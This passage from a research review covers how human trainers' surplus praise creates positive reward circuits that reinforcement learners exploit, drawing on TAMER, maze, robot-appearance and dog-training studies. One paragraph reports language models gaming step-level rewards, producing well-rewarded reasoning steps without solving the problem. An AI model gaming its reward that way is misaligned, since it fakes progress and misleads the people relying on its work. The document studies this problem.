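Success fell as the discount factor rose. Robots with a discount factor of 0 were far more likely to reach the water all five times than robots with a discount factor of 1 (p = 0.0006), and more likely than those at 0.9 (p = 0.03). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. The groups had only seven to ten trainers each, so the general trend is more trustworthy than any single comparison.

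Two thirds of the trainers gave more positive than negative reward. The figure for Sophie's Kitchen is close, at 69.8%, but it is the share of rewards that were positive, not the share of trainers. All ten trainers at a discount factor of 0 gave mostly positive reward, while most of those at 0.99 and 1 gave mostly negative reward.

At every discount factor, the trainers whose robots never reached the water had a more positive balance of feedback than all the trainers whose robots did. Positive circuits explain this well, because the trainers who praised most gave their robots the strongest incentive to stay away from the water. If trainers had simply been grading what they saw, the failing robots should have received more blame.

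Knox and Stone then looked for circuits directly. Of the 42 reward models that trainers had created, 35 (83.3%) contained at least one loop with a positive sum. A robot maximising reward under any of these 35 models, with a discount factor of 1, would never have gone to the water. (The figure of 66.7% in the 2013 paper appears to be the share of mostly positive trainers, given by mistake.) Even half of the mostly negative trainers had created a circuit. The seven trainers who had not created one had all given less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of blame.

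Some trainers seem to have adapted. One, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, wrote afterwards that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." This trainer gave up on praise because it seemed to have no effect, just as trainers in Sophie's Kitchen may have given up on punishment. The balance between praise and punishment evidently depends on the learner as well as the trainer. It can even start out negative, as in a navigation task in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), where the vast majority of early feedback discouraged wrong moves.

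#### When the task carried on

For the continuing version, Knox and Stone changed only how the algorithm treated reaching the water. The robot still returned to the start afterwards, but the algorithm now treated that return as an ordinary move, so rewards from the next trip counted towards the value of finishing the current one. In the loop example, the path then yields a reward of 0.5 per step indefinitely. At a discount factor of 0.99 it is worth 50, compared with 30 for the loop, and it is worth more than the loop at every discount factor below 1.

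The trainers now had about the same success at all discount factors below 1, with the most at 0.99, where 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times. Only 12 of 23 did at a discount factor of 1, but that setting makes little sense in a task without an end. Praise was also no longer linked to failure. At discount factors up to 0.9, more successful robots received more positive feedback, as one would expect from people who grade what they see.

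The far-sighted robots had also learned more than a single route. When the researchers started trained robots from ten squares away from the best path, 18 of the 19 successful robots at 0.99 found the water from all ten. When the researchers blocked the best path near the end, nine of the 19 found another way. Only one of 14 did so at 0.9, and none did at 0.7 or 0. Robots at different settings may have visited different squares during training, which may explain part of the advantage.

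Comparing the two versions of the maze is slightly risky because the researchers recruited the trainers at different times. In the experiment with a pit, they avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to a version. The pit was closer to the start than the water and sent the robot back when it fell in. With VI-TAMER at 0.99, the 15 robots in the continuing version did much better than the 16 in the episodic version (p < 0.0001 for reaching the water ten times). This is the strongest evidence in the series that treating a task as continuing helps.

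#### When the robot could not plan for the whole maze

A learner can constantly recalculate the values of all thirty squares. In a larger task, it has to concentrate on nearby states, as Q-learning does. Knox and Stone tested a version of VI-TAMER that does this by simulating 40-step trips from the robot's current position.

In the continuing maze, the median robot with this version needed 250 steps to find the water for the first time, compared with 70 for the original. Treating the task as continuing no longer produced a clear benefit. The researchers again attribute this to surplus praise, but through a different mechanism. All values start at zero and most rewards are positive, so squares the robot has considered often have higher values than squares it hasn't. The robot stays where it has already collected praise, and the trainer never gets a chance to reward the squares near the water.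 Maps of the learned values fit this account, since distant squares often still had their starting value of zero.

The second mountain car analysis, new in the 2014 article, was more encouraging. With the same recorded rewards, the continuing version beat the episodic one at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by as much as 153 steps per attempt at 0.99. But performance still fell steadily above 0.7 and was poor above 0.9.

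Surprisingly, in the episodic version of the pit experiment, the robots that planned only locally did better than the ones that planned for the whole maze (p = 0.04 for reaching the water ten times). Knox and Stone suggest that the local planners were less likely to find the positive circuits, so their weaker planning may have helped them because the objective was wrong.

### An honest trainer can set the same trap

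These experiments show that positive bias does harm, whatever its cause, but not that trainers meant to be encouraging. The researchers used the questionnaire after the grid-world sessions mainly to exclude people who had not followed the instructions, and did not analyse why trainers gave praise.

A positive circuit can arise even when every reward is deserved, if a trainer fails to punish backward steps. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for every step towards the water and stays silent after every step away from it, a strategy the 2014 article mentions as plausible. VI-TAMER treated silence as a reward of zero, so a robot that paces forwards and backwards receives +1, 0, +1, 0 and so on. At a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth about 50, while walking straight to the water in 19 steps is worth about 17.

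A learner can also be trapped when its rewards come from a program instead of a person. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), a program rewards a learner for acting like an expert. If the reward is never negative, the learner can gain by alternating between expert and non-expert moves instead of finishing, which the paper calls "survival bias".

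Language models that earn rewards for intermediate steps show similar behaviour, even though those rewards are not meant as encouragement. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to produce well-rewarded thinking steps without solving the problem, and attributes this to adding up step rewards. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Its reward for good steps rose while its reward for results fell. Reducing the weight of the step rewards to zero partway through training lessened the problem.

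### What the remedies cost

Heavy discounting and continuing tasks both change the algorithm without changing the interface. Knox and Stone recommend using one or the other for a learner that may have to reach a goal. They suggest heavy discounting for practical applications and leave far-sighted learning in continuing tasks to further research because of its difficulty with large tasks.

Heavy discounting is the more dependable of the two, but it moves work from the learner to the trainer. A learner that only counts the next reward can't use the fact that the water is in the top corner. The trainer has to tell it which way to turn on every square and teach it a detour if the path is blocked.

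In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal taught a robot called Nexi to approach an object and stop in front of it. The robot had four possible actions and knew only the distance and direction of the object. Knox, who had invented the method with Stone, was the trainer, and he still needed about 27 minutes of active training. Some of that time went on the robot's slow movements, which lasted up to 2.5 seconds each, but an untrained person with a more complicated task would presumably need much longer.

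Treating the task as continuing preserves the learner's ability to plan and removes the hidden penalty for finishing that comes from the convention of valuing endings at zero. Designers sometimes remove endings for other reasons. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) removed all attempts of variable length because an ending, such as a fall, gave the learner information about the task that no human had provided.

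*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) takes a different approach, altering the praise before the learner uses it. When a trainer has praised too many poor moves, the method randomly turns some of that praise into blame.

Heavy discounting and continuing tasks both work when the trainer is too generous overall but still prefers good moves to bad ones. Neither deals with encouragement in the strict sense. Suppose the trainer feels sorry for the wandering robot and gives it 0.6 per step on the loop, but only 0.5 on the path, where it seems to be managing by itself. In a continuing task with a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth 60 and the path 50. TAMER fails too, because at the junction it predicts 0.6 for turning into the loop and 0.5 for turning towards the goal, and subtracting a constant from both predictions doesn't change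 which is larger.

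## Praise for pet-like and cute robots

People who sympathize with robots presumably sympathize more with some than with others. Thomaz and colleagues proposed that trainers praise a learner because they see it as a social partner that needs encouragement. If so, a robot puppy should get more praise than an arrow on a screen for the same performance, whereas appearance shouldn't matter if trainers are only grading.

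This reasoning has two gaps. People might praise a cute robot more just because they like it, without meaning to encourage it. And if they see even a plain machine as social enough to deserve encouragement, its looks might make no difference. The clearest sign of encouragement would be extra praise for a cute robot's mistakes from people who believed the praise would help it learn. Nobody seems to have reported such a result, although some researchers collected much of the data needed to check for it.

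### A quiz game with a robot dog

Bartneck, Reichenbach and Carpenter (2008), in *The carrot and the stick*, had people play a quiz in teams of two. Both players named or counted the objects in a picture, and the participant then saw whether each answer was right. The participant could give the partner any number of plus points for a right answer or minus points for a wrong one. Right answers from either player raised the team's score, while the plus and minus points counted in a separate contest for the best individual. The researchers set the partner's error rate at 20% or 40%.

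In a pilot, 12 students each played with five supposed partners: a human, a computer and three robots that they saw only in photographs. The robots were a machine-like humanoid called Tron-X, a very human-looking android called PKD, and Sony's robot dog AIBO. The type of partner had no significant overall effect on how often or how heavily people praised or punished, though its effects on the size of the praise (p = 0.096) and the frequency of punishment (p = 0.090) were close to significant.

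Some comparisons between pairs of partners favoured AIBO, including those at the 20% error rate, where participants punished it less often than the human (p = 0.039) and the computer (p = 0.020). But the five partners form ten pairs, and the usual correction for ten comparisons requires a p-value below 0.005, so the pilot provides only weak evidence. Some participants explained that they found AIBO "very cute" and did not want to punish it, which is a reason to punish a robot less but not necessarily to praise it more.

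In the main study, 25 students each played with AIBO and with a human. Twelve sat back to back with their partner in the same room, where AIBO's motors were clearly audible. The other 13 had a partner in another room. Participants praised AIBO more often than the human (F(1,23) = 7.056, p = 0.014), but each instance of praise was not significantly more generous. They punished the two equally. Neither the error rate nor the partner's presence in the room affected praise.

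This is fairly good evidence that people praise a robot dog more than a person, but poor evidence that they meant the praise as encouragement. The rules allowed plus points only after a right answer, so all the extra praise AIBO received was for good performance, and a learning algorithm would have had little trouble learning from it.

Participants also had no reason to think they were teaching. Nobody told them whether points would affect the partner's performance. They knew that partners could award points too, and that everyone would learn the totals at the end. A plus point could easily have been a courtesy to a teammate. It also helped the teammate in the individual contest, so some participants may have given fewer plus points to a human rival than to a robot dog.

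Bartneck and colleagues suggest another explanation, that AIBO exceeded participants' expectations. Participants had heard that the task would be much harder for a robot than for a person, and they were more satisfied with AIBO's performance than with the human's (p = 0.036) even though the error rates were the same. On this account, they were still evaluating AIBO's performance, but by a lower standard, which is not the kind of evaluation learning algorithms are designed for.

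Only five of the 25 participants, and one of the 12 in the pilot, said afterwards that they had believed they were playing with a real robot. Bartneck and colleagues point out that asking people whether they really believed something invites them to doubt it. Still, many of these students may have given extra points to a dog they suspected was a prop, much as Knox and colleagues' Tetris students gave mostly praise to what they took for a recording.

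Bartneck and colleagues recommend that robots pay more attention to praise than to punishment, because praise depended on how performance compared with expectations. The case for the opposite advice is at least as good. Both partners made the same share of errors, so the extra praise reflected how people saw the robot and carried no information about its answers, whereas punishment was not distorted in this way.

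### One robot with two faces

A comparison between a dog and a human cannot isolate the effect of cuteness. Eggers and colleagues came closer by using a single robot and changing only the eyes on an iPad attached to its head. One face had large eyes halfway down, which left a big forehead like a baby's, while the other had smaller eyes higher up. The 14 participants rated the first face 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness and the second 2.79, a significant difference (p < 0.01).

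For each face, participants watched four recordings of the robot trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in the right place. Two attempts went well and two clearly failed. Participants could at any time press one key for positive feedback or another for negative. They knew their feedback would not affect the recordings, but were told that the researchers would use it later.

On average, participants gave the cuter face 2.65 positive signals for each negative one (roughly 73% praise) and the plainer face 1.71 (roughly 63%). The difference was not significant at the conventional level. The p-value was 0.061 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and would be about 0.12 on a two-tailed test. Eggers and colleagues acknowledge this in their results but conclude that cuteness "does have a statistical impact" on the ratio, although their data support only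 a possible trend.

The order of the faces also affected their cuteness ratings. The cute face scored 3.71 and the plain one 3.14 when seen first, a gap of 0.57, but 4.29 and 2.43 when seen second, a gap of 1.86. Much of the difference in ratings therefore seems to have come from seeing the faces one after the other. Participants rated each face's cuteness before giving feedback, so some may have guessed the hypothesis.

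The balance of successes and failures is an advantage over Sophie's Kitchen, because a robot that fails half the time does not obviously deserve mostly praise. However, a failed attempt can include good moves, such as reaching towards the toy. Comparing feedback on the failed attempts alone would have been a better test of encouragement. Eggers and colleagues recorded the feedback for each attempt but published only the overall ratios.

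Many participants seemed to empathise with the robot and encouraged it aloud, or remarked that it "is trying his best". They did this with both faces, so very little cuteness was needed to prompt it. It is unknown whether the same people also pressed the positive key out of sympathy.

### A dog, a robot, a snake and an arrow

The largest test of appearance used pictures on a screen and a learner that actually learned from the feedback. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to train a character to chase away objects that approached from the edges of the screen. Trainers could reward or punish each move, or do nothing. The character was a dog chasing rats, a robot chasing batteries, a snake chasing birds or an arrow chasing squares. There were 162 recruits for the dog and the robot,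 162 for the snake and 120 for the arrow. The researchers expected trainers to be more reluctant to punish the dog.

They called a trainer's strategy balanced if the trainer responded to more than half of the correct moves and more than half of the incorrect ones. A reward-focused trainer responded to most correct moves but let most incorrect ones pass in silence. These are the shares in sessions where the learner got at least half of the task right:

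| Learner's appearance | Sessions | Balanced | Reward-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 178 | 85% | 14% |
| Robot | 213 | 88% | 10% |
| Snake | 76 | 84% | 9% |
| Arrow | 52 | 83% | 12% |

Trainers were about as lenient with the arrow as with the dog. The differences between the dog and the robot were not significant (p > 0.21), nor were those between the snake and the arrow.

A cry of pain may have affected trainers more than a picture did. In two further batches, the dog cried out whenever the trainer punished it, and 17 of 71 sessions (24%) were reward-focused, compared with 30 of 230 (13%) in the batches without the cry or any other addition. The researchers' tests found no significant differences among the conditions, and they couldn't tell whether people had their speakers on. If the effect is real, the cry changed trainers' willingness to punish rather than their praise for mistakes.

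Loftin and colleagues could also check feedback against the correct move, which Thomaz and colleagues did not do in the kitchen task. They estimated that people training the dog or the robot misjudged only 3.4% of the moves they responded to. This figure includes both punishment for correct moves and praise for incorrect ones, so praise for mistakes must have been rare. But trainers had little reason to console the learner, because the right move was obvious, a new object arrived every two seconds, and trainers earned a bonus if the learner reached 90% accuracy.

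### What people say to robots and how they score failure

A robot's appearance may affect the form of feedback more than the balance of positive and negative feedback. In *Users' Interaction with a Pet-Robot and a Humanoid* (Austermann, Yamada and colleagues, 2010), six people taught commands to a dog-shaped robot and ten taught a humanoid. Five of the six rewarded the dog by touching it, while one of the ten touched the humanoid. About 70% of the spoken feedback to the dog commented on its performance ("well done"), compared with 38% for the humanoid, although one might expect people to be more indulgent with a pet. The humanoid more often received personal remarks such as "thank you". The paper does not report what share of the feedback was positive for either robot.

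A more recent experiment measured how generously people score a physical robot's failures. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people watch a robot play Set, a game in which players look for three cards that match or differ according to certain rules. The robot's screen showed eyes that looked happy or sad after each attempt. Participants scored every attempt from 1 to 10, on the understanding that their scores would help the robot learn later.

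The average score was 5.53, almost exactly the middle of the scale, even though the robot failed in 26 of its 34 attempts. Successes averaged 9.87 and failures 4.20. If participants had given 10 for every success and 1 for every failure, the average would have been about 3.1.

Most of this leniency looks like partial credit. The researchers modelled each person's scores using two measures of how close the robot came to a correct answer, and on average these explained 84% of the variation. Scores were also unrelated to how hard the participant had found the same puzzle (r = 0.01), whereas a sympathetic trainer might go easier on the robot when the puzzle was hard. Neither check would detect a trainer who, out of kindness, added the same small bonus to every score.

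Partial credit can still create a positive circuit if a designer feeds the raw scores to a reward-maximising algorithm. With little discounting, a robot that fails three times and then succeeds collects about 22.5 points, while one that succeeds immediately collects 9.87. Georgiou and colleagues avoided this by training a model to predict the score of each selection instead of adding scores up. The designer's choice of zero point determines whether a 4 counts as praise, and the trainers had no say in that choice.

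There is little evidence on whether children encourage a robot more readily than adults do. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues, 2025), pupils aged eight and nine taught French to a small humanoid that learned by TAMER. The children marked its answers correct or incorrect, and were right 89% of the time for vocabulary and 74% for grammar. The paper doesn't report how many of their errors favoured the robot. Even if most did, the children may have thought the robot's wrong answers were right, since they were still learning French themselves.

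### Turning some of the praise into blame

Stochastic TAMER, the method by which Eggers and colleagues turn some praise into blame, doesn't depend on why trainers praise too much. It has three steps:

1. It keeps a score of how reliable the trainer is, and lowers the score when the trainer praises an action that the task's own programmed reward marks as poor.
2. If the score falls below a threshold, it turns each positive signal into a negative one with probability p.
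3. If the score stays low, it gradually raises p.

A small calculation shows why this might help. Suppose a trainer sends +1 for an action with probability q and −1 otherwise. After the random flips, the average signal for that action is

2q(1 − p) − 1

Suppose a trainer praises a good action 90% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time. Without flips, the average feedback is 0.8 for the good action and 0.2 for the bad one, so a TAMER robot that tries the bad action first will stick with it. Flipping praise to criticism with probability p = 0.25 lowers the averages to 0.35 and −0.10, so the robot gives up the bad action and looks for another.

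If p rises above about 0.44, however, the average for the good action also drops below zero and the robot abandons that too. Flipping can't correct for a trainer who praises the bad action more often than the good one, because the bad action still has the higher average. If the trainer praises everything, the flips only add noise.

A more basic problem is that the algorithm needs a programmed reward, and human feedback is most useful where nobody has written one. If a designer has one, the algorithm could use it to discard only the undeserved praise, or learn from it directly, instead of flipping both deserved and undeserved praise.

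Eggers and colleagues tested Stochastic TAMER in Wumpus World, a simulated grid where the learner must reach a treasure while avoiding holes and a monster. With ideal feedback, it performed exactly like ordinary TAMER. When half of the feedback was positive, it did better than ordinary TAMER and reached a positive total by the sixth attempt. When 66.67% was positive, ordinary TAMER never scored above −18, while Stochastic TAMER did better but stayed at or below zero for all ten attempts. The last setting is the most realistic of the three because its ratio of two positive signals to one negative falls between the ratios that people gave the robot's two faces.

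## Virtual animal training and the view that rewards are messages

Stochastic TAMER treats surplus praise as the trainer's mistake. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, suggest that the problem is how the learner interprets the praise. On their view, a trainer who says "good" is telling the learner that it has just taken the right step. She doesn't mean the praise as a reward to accumulate, so she has no reason to work out the total. This is the strongest rival to the encouragement explanation, because it can account for why praise causes a reward-maximising algorithm to fail without assuming that trainers feel anything for the learner.

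### Two learners a trainer might have in mind

Ho and colleagues modeled two kinds of learner that a trainer might expect to be teaching. The models show which kind her feedback would succeed in teaching, but they do not describe how she thinks.

The reward-maximising learner is the one from the earlier sections, with the trainer's feedback as its only reward. The action-feedback learner treats each signal as an evaluation of one action. In the 2015 version, it stores the signal and picks the action with the best evaluation. A reward-maximising learner with a discount factor of zero would do the same, and TAMER is close to such a learner. The two models can therefore behave differently only if the reward-maximising learner gives weight to future rewards.

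Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, gave the action-feedback learner a more careful form. It starts with a list of all the policies that the trainer might want to teach, and revises the probability of each policy π* as the trainer's signals f arrive:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

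Each factor is the probability that a trainer with that policy in mind would have sent that signal. In the computer version, this probability is 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) if the action is right under the policy and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) if it is wrong. Their ratio is e^(2f), so praise of +0.5 multiplies the odds that the action is right by about 2.7, a scolding of −0.5 divides them by about 2.7, and silence leaves them unchanged. If the trainer praises the same step a hundred times, the learner becomes more certain that it is right but gains nothing by going back to repeat it.

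### The dog, the path and the garden

Ho and colleagues use the example of a dog called Fido, whose owner wants him to walk home without trampling the flowerbeds. The lawn is a three-by-three grid of tiles. Fido starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. The path runs up the left side and along the top, so four steps (up, up, right, right) take him home. The other four tiles are garden.

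When Fido takes his first step up the path, his owner should praise him if he treats feedback as a judgment of each action, because the step is right. If he maximises reward instead, she should give him little or nothing for the step and save the reward for when he reaches the house.

Suppose the owner gives Fido +1 for each step that goes forwards along the path or leaves the garden, and −1 for every other step. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking home is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44. Fido can also go up, up and right, then down twice through the garden and left to where he started. This earns him +1, +1, +1, −1, −1 and +1, and repeating it forever is worth about 4.09. A shorter loop that crosses only one garden tile is worth 5.76. Both loops are positive circuits, even though the owner punishes every wrong step as heavily as she praises every right one.

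She could remove the shorter loop by making her praise much weaker than her punishment, though a trainer who thinks of praise as a verdict would not think to calculate how much weaker. The loop contains three praised steps and one punished step, so, ignoring discounting, each piece of praise would have to be less than a third the size of the punishment.

### Feedback for single steps

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited through Mechanical Turk trained a "school" of 24 dogs. Each dog made one move, and together the 24 moves covered everything a dog could do on the lawn. After each move, the trainer set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through "Bad dog", doing nothing and "Good dog!" to a few treats (+1). The experiment therefore recorded each trainer's feedback on every possible move, which was not possible for the trainers in Sophie's Kitchen.

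Ho and colleagues then added up the feedback each trainer would have given a dog for the six-step loop. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 trainers.

Of the 39 trainers, 35 thought that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. So by their own account of what dogs like, most of them had made the loop attractive. The researchers asked about this because the trainers might have believed that dogs mind a scolding much more than they enjoy praise, in which case the loop would not tempt a dog.

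It is less clear that they were sending the messages that the action-feedback model describes. When Ho and colleagues grouped people by the similarity of their feedback, 17 of the 39 (44%) gave feedback that closely matched the model. Another 17 praised any step that ended on the path, even if the dog was walking away from the house, and punished steps in the garden, which the researchers call "state training". The other five followed neither pattern, and only one of them gave feedback that would suit a reward-maximising learner. The 2019 paper regroups the same data with a different measure of similarity and gets groups of 15, 16 and 8.

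Trainers who used state training do not seem to have misunderstood the task, since most of them had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or assumed that a dog can tell path from garden. The experiment is far better evidence against the reward-maximising model, which fit one trainer in 39, than for the action-feedback model, which fit fewer than half.

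The slider also mixed treats and shocks, which look like payment, with words, which look like messages, so in 2019 Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new people. Half used a scale of shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and half used only scolding and praise. If people used biscuits as payment, they should have been more careful with them than with praise. But 36 of the 40 people using the physical scale created at least one positive circuit, as did 35 of the 40 using the verbal scale.

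### One dog over several days

A trainer who gives incentives might start generously and cut back once the dog has learned. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog for eight "days" of up to six steps each. The researchers had fixed all the dog's moves in advance. It made mostly wrong moves at first, improved, and walked home perfectly on days 6 and 7. On day 8 it walked the six-step loop. The trainers did not notice that their feedback had no effect, and on average they rated the dog's responsiveness at 3.45 out of 5.

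In a longer version with 41 people, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before the loop. In the master's thesis *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, Ho (2015) counts how many of these trainers still gave the loop a positive total reward.

| Experiment | Trainers | Average total for the loop | Trainers with a positive total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps by 24 dogs | 39 | +1.20 | 36 |
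| One dog, two perfect days | 37 | +0.67 | 24 |
| One dog, seven perfect days | 41 | +0.19 | 21 |

The last average does not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.15). Trainers still praised correct steps on the way, giving them about 0.4 on average, a little less than a "Good dog!". But praise had fallen enough that, for about half of the trainers, the loop no longer produced a positive total reward.

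Ho and colleagues count these results in favour of the message view, because someone managing incentives would have removed the loop much sooner. That seems right for the half who left it in place. For the others, falling praise fits both views, since people may praise less either because the dog has learned the lesson or to wean it off rewards. Ho found that people with some experience of training dogs cut their praise much more sharply than others, which looks more like weaning. The lower totals may also have a simpler cause, since people probably scold a dog more harshly for walking into the flowerbeds after a perfect week than they would scold a stranger's dog.

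Experience did not reliably keep people from creating loops. In the first experiment, dog owners and parents were no better than others at avoiding them, and people who reported more experience with dogs gave slightly more reward for the loop (r = 0.33, p = 0.04). Ho compared many such traits, so these differences are suggestive at most.

### When the dog really did exploit the praise

Positive circuits do not prove that a trainer meant her praise as a message, because she might have meant it as an incentive and failed to foresee the loop. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that programmers make the same mistake. Nobody in the first experiment saw a dog walk in circles. A better test is whether people change their feedback once they see a learner exploiting it.

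The 2019 paper reports three experiments of this kind, each with 180 new participants. Every participant trained one of six learners for ten days of up to ten steps. Two were action-feedback learners, and the other four maximised reward, either by trial and error or by planning ahead. These four started with either neutral or optimistic estimates for moves they had not yet tried.

The researchers first ran simulated trainers to check that the task was possible. A trainer that gave praise only for reaching the house, and punished steps into the garden or back along the path, could teach all six learners. A trainer that praised every correct step worked mainly with the action-feedback learners.

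The human trainers got results like those of the simulated trainer that praised every right step. They taught all the types of learner to stay on the path, but only the action-feedback learners reliably went on into the house. The others tended to go back for more praise. In the version where the dogs sometimes moved at random, the learners that planned ahead did worse than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding the loops. Weaker planners had also done better in Knox and Stone's maze with a pit. The outcome was also much the same when the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

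Most trainers did not correct their feedback. When the dogs sometimes moved at random, trainers gave reward-maximising learners no less praise for steps along the path than they gave action-feedback learners (p = 0.86). The planners, which exploited praise best, received slightly more of it than the trial-and-error learners. When the dogs never moved at random, trainers of reward-maximising learners gave relatively more praise for the steps nearest the house. With Alex, the type of learner made no detectable difference.

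The results in the master's thesis are more mixed. In this earlier version of the experiment, the dogs never moved at random, so a trainer could see exactly what her feedback had taught. Ho looked at the trainers whose dogs had walked straight home on at least one day. Among those with reward-maximising dogs, praise for steps along the path had dropped before the first perfect day, by enough to remove the loops. Some of these trainers also wrote that they had realised the dog was trying to get more rewards.

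Ho selected these people because they had succeeded, and people who happened to cut their praise were more likely to succeed. The written comments suggest that at least some of them cut it for a reason. The number who succeeded also varied greatly with the learner. Of the 30 people who trained the neutral planner, 21 had a perfect day, compared with 2 of the 30 who trained the optimistic trial-and-error learner.

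The two accounts are compatible, because the 2019 analysis compares averages for everyone who trained a given learner and could easily miss a minority who changed how they trained. Most people kept praising right steps while the dog circled, and some worked out why it was circling when its behaviour made the reason obvious. That fits a strong habit of treating praise as a message better than it fits a fixed belief about how dogs learn.

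Ho and colleagues assume that the dog wants nothing except the trainer's rewards, but a real dog gets tired and may want to go home. A trainer who had a real dog in mind could therefore have meant her praise as an incentive and still had little reason to worry that the dog would circle endlessly. The questions about what dogs prefer don't rule this out, because they covered only short sequences of scolding and praise.

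### Why a learner should treat a trainer differently from the world

The experiments concern what trainers do, whereas Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that a learner should not treat a trainer's feedback like reward from the environment.

Their argument depends on the difference between reward and value. Honey is a reward because an animal enjoys it without learning to. Walking to the shop that sells honey has value because it leads to honey. The environment supplies only rewards, which nobody put there to teach the learner anything. The learner has to work out the values by trying things. If the shop stops selling honey, the learner should stop going there.

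A trainer, by contrast, already considers future consequences when giving praise, which is also the reasoning behind TAMER. A learner that treats praise as something to collect ignores the trainer's judgment about those consequences and adopts a goal the trainer never intended, which is to be praised as often as possible.

Ho and colleagues work through several cases of this. Suppose a trainer feeds a pigeon whenever it moves towards a button. A pigeon that maximises food can pace back and forth like the robot in the maze. To prevent this, the trainer has to punish every backward move, and has more moves to watch as the task grows. A pigeon that understood the food as "you're getting closer" would carry on to the button.

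Or suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys, then leaves the room. She has no reason to continue if she shared for the praise, but if she took the praise as evidence that sharing is worthwhile, his silence is not evidence against it. Likewise, a signal of zero in the action-feedback formula leaves every probability unchanged.

A learner that infers why it received a signal can also learn about things it has not tried. For example, a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair, from which he could reach the kitchen counter and a shiny knife. If he understands that she scolded him because the chair was the first step toward the knife, he can infer that the counter and the knife are forbidden too. He has no reason to think that the refrigerator in the same kitchen is also forbidden.

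Treating rewards as messages requires a trainer with intentions and a learner that can tell which signals she intended. Ho and colleagues note that when classmates laugh at someone for passing gas, they usually don't mean that he should do it again. The trainer must also know the task, and her praise must mean what the learner takes it to mean. Encouragement violates this last condition because the trainer praises a step she knows is wrong.

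This is a convincing argument about how to build a learner, but the evidence that people learn this way is weaker. Ho and colleagues call it circumstantial, and much of it comes from studies of how children imitate adults. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* adds more direct evidence, reporting that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it gets its message across. However, this finding concerns punishment, and trainers seem to give praise too freely.

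### Messages or encouragement?

The three views make different predictions about the same two kinds of step.

| Step | Incentives for a maximiser | Messages | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right step on the way to the goal | Little or no praise | Praise | Praise |
| Wrong step | Enough punishment to make every loop a loss | Blame | Praise, at least sometimes |

The animal-training experiments mostly concern right steps, and for those they show clearly that few people plan their rewards to suit an agent that maximises reward. This result fits both the view that rewards are messages and the view that they are encouragement, because trainers would praise right steps in either case. Only feedback for wrong steps can distinguish the two views.

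The first experiment provides some evidence on wrong steps. Feedback averaged −0.03 across all 24 moves, so praise did not outweigh blame. That average may still have been lenient, because only eight of the moves go forwards along the path or leave the garden, and a strict trainer who used praise and blame of equal size would have averaged well below zero. At least some of the difference comes from the state trainers, who praised dogs for walking back along the path.

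Their praise for wrong steps looks more like a message such as "the path is allowed" than like consolation, because the same people punished dogs in the garden, where a dog was in the most trouble. But the experiment gave trainers little reason to console. Each dog made one move and was then replaced by another, so no trainer watched a dog struggle.

The experiments with a single dog were a better opportunity to test whether trainers are gentler with early mistakes, because the dog did badly for the first two days. However, Ho and colleagues analysed the feedback for right steps and for the final loop, not for those early mistakes. Ho's thesis comes closer to testing this, with learners that really learned. Ho describes the feedback for moves from the path, both right and wrong, as consistent over the ten days. A trainer who comforts beginners and grades competent learners should have changed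 her feedback as the learner improved, so this consistency is mild evidence that rewards are messages. Ho did not specifically test whether trainers were gentler with early mistakes.

The message view also does not explain why trainers would praise a beginner more often than they blame it, as they did in the first quarter of the Sophie's Kitchen sessions.

Both views could be true of the same trainer. *Social is special* describes a toddler, Maria, who is trying and failing to open a box. Her mother smiles and encourages her, and Ho and colleagues expect Maria to take this as a message that she is on her way to opening it. The mother is both encouraging Maria and telling her something. But the message is about the whole attempt, and the action-feedback model can only treat it as a judgment of Maria's last action. If any encouraging smile counts as a message, the message view no longer predicts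 blame for wrong steps, and no experiment on praise could distinguish the two views.

The difference matters for remedies, because a learner that reads praise as a verdict avoids the loops but can still be misled by consolation. Najar and Chetouani describe evaluative feedback as telling the learner directly whether its action was optimal, which is false when a trainer praises a wrong move out of kindness. Suppose Fido is halfway up the left side of the lawn, with three possible moves that he considers equally likely to be right. He steps back towards the start, and his owner, feeling sorry for him, says "Good dog!" (+0.5). Under the formula from the 2019 paper, his estimate of the probability that stepping back was right rises from 33% to about 58%, so he will do it again the next time he stands there. One scolding of −0.5 would bring the estimate back to 33%, but if she had consoled him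 three times, it would take three scoldings.

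## Feedback that depends on how well the learner is doing

Praise for an imperfect move can be both kind and accurate. Suppose Fido normally walks straight through the flowerbeds, and one day he takes a long detour around them. His owner wants him to use the path, but she will probably still say "Good dog!" because the detour is better than what he usually does. A month later, when he uses the path almost every day, she may scold him for the same detour.

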